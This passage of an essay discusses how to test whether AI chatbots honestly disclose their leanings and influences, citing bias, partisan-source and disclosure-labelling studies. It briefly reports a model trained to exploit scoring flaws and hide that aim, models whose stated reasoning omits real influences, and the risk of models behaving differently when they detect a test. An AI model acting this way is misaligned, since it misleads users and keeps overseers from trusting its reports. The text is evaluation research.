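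*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation can leave out a hint that influenced the answer and still be faithful to the model's reasoning. That matters to researchers studying how a model reasons, but a disclosure with the same omission is flawed even if it is faithful, because a user can't allow for an influence that the answer doesn't mention.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on more realistic decisions about job, loan and university applications. The researchers changed one detail at a time and looked for details that altered decisions but rarely appeared in the models' reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where it changed the decision. Given two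 applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. To check their method, the researchers also planted secret biases in a model, and the method caught 85 per cent of them.

The method would also work for contested value questions. If an assistant says it supports assisted dying because of personal choice, testers could describe a patient whose wishes nobody knows and see whether its support falls. They could also replace "assisted dying" with "assisted suicide". If its support changed with the name but not with the patient's wishes, personal choice was not its real reason.

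Developers are trying to train models to report on themselves more honestly. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI has had models write a "confession" after each answer and rewarded the confession only for honesty. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that makes models report what they have learned. In a test on a model that had learned to exploit flaws in a scoring system and to hide this aim, the add-on revealed 16 of the model's 52 trained behaviours but never the aim behind them. For now, outsiders have to check a model's description of itself against its behaviour.

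### What the answer leaves out

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested one kind of completeness before the 2026 midterm elections. Its analysts published the results in *Politico* magazine on 25 September, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes them at length. The analysts chose 12 partisan websites, six on the left and six on the right, that present themselves as independent local news, and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues those sites had covered.

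Of the 168 answers, 81 (48.2 per cent) cited at least one of the partisan sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7 per cent of answers, the partisan sites were the only sources cited in the text. ChatGPT cited them most often, in 70.8 per cent of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2 per cent. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts thought the reason might simply be that the left-leaning sites published more.

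NewsGuard built its questions from the partisan sites' own coverage, so the 48.2 per cent is not a rate for election questions in general. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. As Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out, the company sells source ratings, including a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

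The American broadcaster NPR found a similar problem a month later. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT picked up such sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited the sites in 19 responses, about half of NPR's test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. NPR could not find out who ran the sites, so ChatGPT could hardly have named the owners. But it could have told users that every Beacon story was about one candidate, or left the site out as Google did.

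Neither test shows whether the partisan sites changed what the chatbots wrote. To find out, testers could remove one influence at a time (a source, an operator's instruction, the assistant's memory of the user) and see whether the answer changes. They could then calculate

completeness = number of influences that changed the answer and that the assistant disclosed / number of influences that changed the answer

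If three influences changed an answer and the assistant mentioned one, its completeness would be 1/3.

### Whether users notice and understand

Complete disclosures are long, and people miss even short ones. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), chatbots promoted certain books to people who were choosing one to keep. Even with a warning at the start and "Sponsored" labels beside the promoted books, participants scored 35.1 per cent when asked which books the chatbot had favoured. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the share who picked a promoted book, which was 61.2 per cent without them and 55.5 per cent with them.

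People can also notice a disclosure that tells them nothing new. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label saying that content was AI-generated, modelled on a rule in the EU's AI Act that took effect in August 2026. Of the people who had seen the label, 97.8 per cent remembered it, but it did not make the chatbot less persuasive. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Among people who had seen no label, 29.5 per cent falsely remembered one, so a memory test needs a comparison group. A better test would ask users to say in their own words which side the assistant favours and which value explains that preference.

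### An experiment with four groups

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also came close to measuring usefulness. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale, but by only 6.3 points among people who had read its instructions, including the order to hide its purpose. The study doesn't show whether this reduction was the right size, because nobody got a balanced answer for comparison. The reduction was right if a balanced answer would also have moved people by about 6 points, but it was half as large as it should have been if a balanced answer would have moved nobody.

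An experiment with four groups could measure how disclosure affects readers' opinions. In this hypothetical design, everyone rates their support for legalising assisted dying from 0 to 100, reads an assistant's answer and rates their support again. Half get a balanced answer and half get one that leans towards legalisation. Within each half, some also read the statement "This assistant usually favours legalising assisted dying."

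| Average change in support | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | +1 | −2 |
| Leaning answer | +9 | +5 |

Without disclosure, the leaning answer moves people 8 points further than the balanced one (9 − 1). A correct discount would therefore be 8 points, which would leave readers of the leaning answer where the balanced answer would have put them. With disclosure, readers discount it by only 4 points (9 − 5), half the right amount.

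Readers have no reason to discount the balanced answer, since the assistant's usual lean did not affect it, yet disclosure lowers support by 3 points there too (1 − (−2)). So only 1 of the 4 points is a response to the slant. The other 3 come from a general suspicion that readers apply to fair and slanted answers alike. Without the balanced groups, the disclosure would have looked moderately successful.

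Comparing the two discounts requires a very large study. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 400 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 4-point discount. For the same chance of detecting the 1-point difference between the two discounts, they would need about 12,500 per group.

The averages can also mislead. If half the readers of the leaning answer discounted it by 16 points and the rest ignored the disclosure, the average discount would be the correct 8 points, although no reader had adjusted correctly. Researchers should at least report supporters and opponents separately. They should also repeat the experiment with an assistant that leans against legalisation, or they could mistake a reaction to one opinion for a reaction to disclosure.

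The balanced answer is a sensible standard when the dispute is about values. When the leaning answer contains better evidence, people should shift their views further, so the correct discount is smaller. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic misconceptions, the correct discount was close to zero.

### How developers could game the tests

A developer could pass an accuracy test with a statement too vague to be false, such as "I may reflect biases in my training." It could pass a completeness test by listing 30 influences and placing the one that mattered near the end. Testers can guard against both by scoring the same disclosure on all four properties, because users who read either statement could not tell which way the assistant leans.

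A developer could also train the model to describe itself correctly only on the issues in a known test. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its past behaviour improved its predictions of its own behaviour narrowly, and also changed that behaviour. Testers should therefore keep some issues secret and measure the model's lean again after any such training. They should also include some questions that look like ordinary users' requests, in case the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

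Exaggerated disclosures are harder to catch. A company could overstate its model's lean so that users ignore the model's accurate but unwelcome statements about crime. Disclosing a small, harmless lean might also make an assistant seem candid about everything. A product's brand can mislead in a similar way, as when a chatbot sold as conservative gives mostly left-leaning arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the company chooses to report, and they want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

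### Comparing both approaches on one scale

Scores for disclosure can't show whether disclosure is better than neutrality, because an assistant that states no view has nothing to score. Tests of neutrality can't show this either if they count any stated opinion as a fault. Trust is also a poor measure for comparing the two, because it doesn't reliably track how much an assistant persuades people. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warnings halved persuasion but lowered trust in AI by less than 1 point out of 100, a drop that could be due to chance.

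A fair comparison of neutral and disclosing assistants needs to measure outcomes that matter whichever approach is right, such as users' factual knowledge. After a conversation about assisted dying, researchers could ask users what the law allows, which countries permit the practice and how often doctors misjudge how long a patient will live. Scores would fall if a disclosing assistant's stated opinion led users who disagreed with it to reject accurate figures, or if a neutral assistant left users thinking that settled facts were in dispute.

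Studies could also measure whether users can state the opposing case. A supporter of legalisation would write the best argument against it, and opponents would try to tell that argument from ones written by their own side. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed this kind of test in 2011 and called it the ideological Turing test. It would show whether people learn more about the other side from hearing a view with its best objection than from reading two evenhanded summaries.

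Researchers could also check whether users' conclusions fit their own values. Before users talk to the assistant, researchers would ask how much weight they give to personal choice and to protecting people at risk. Afterwards, they would ask which law users prefer. If users' preferences matched the assistant's leaning more closely than their own priorities, the assistant would have made part of the decision for them.

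The comparison would need conversations of similar length, since an assistant that makes more claims may both teach and persuade more. It would also need a group that reads an encyclopedia article, because the two assistants could perform equally well but both do worse than the article. Repeating the questions a month later would show what users had retained. Researchers should decide in advance how much each outcome counts, because disclosure might help people state the opposing case while making them less willing to accept facts, and no experiment can determine how to weigh one effect against the other.
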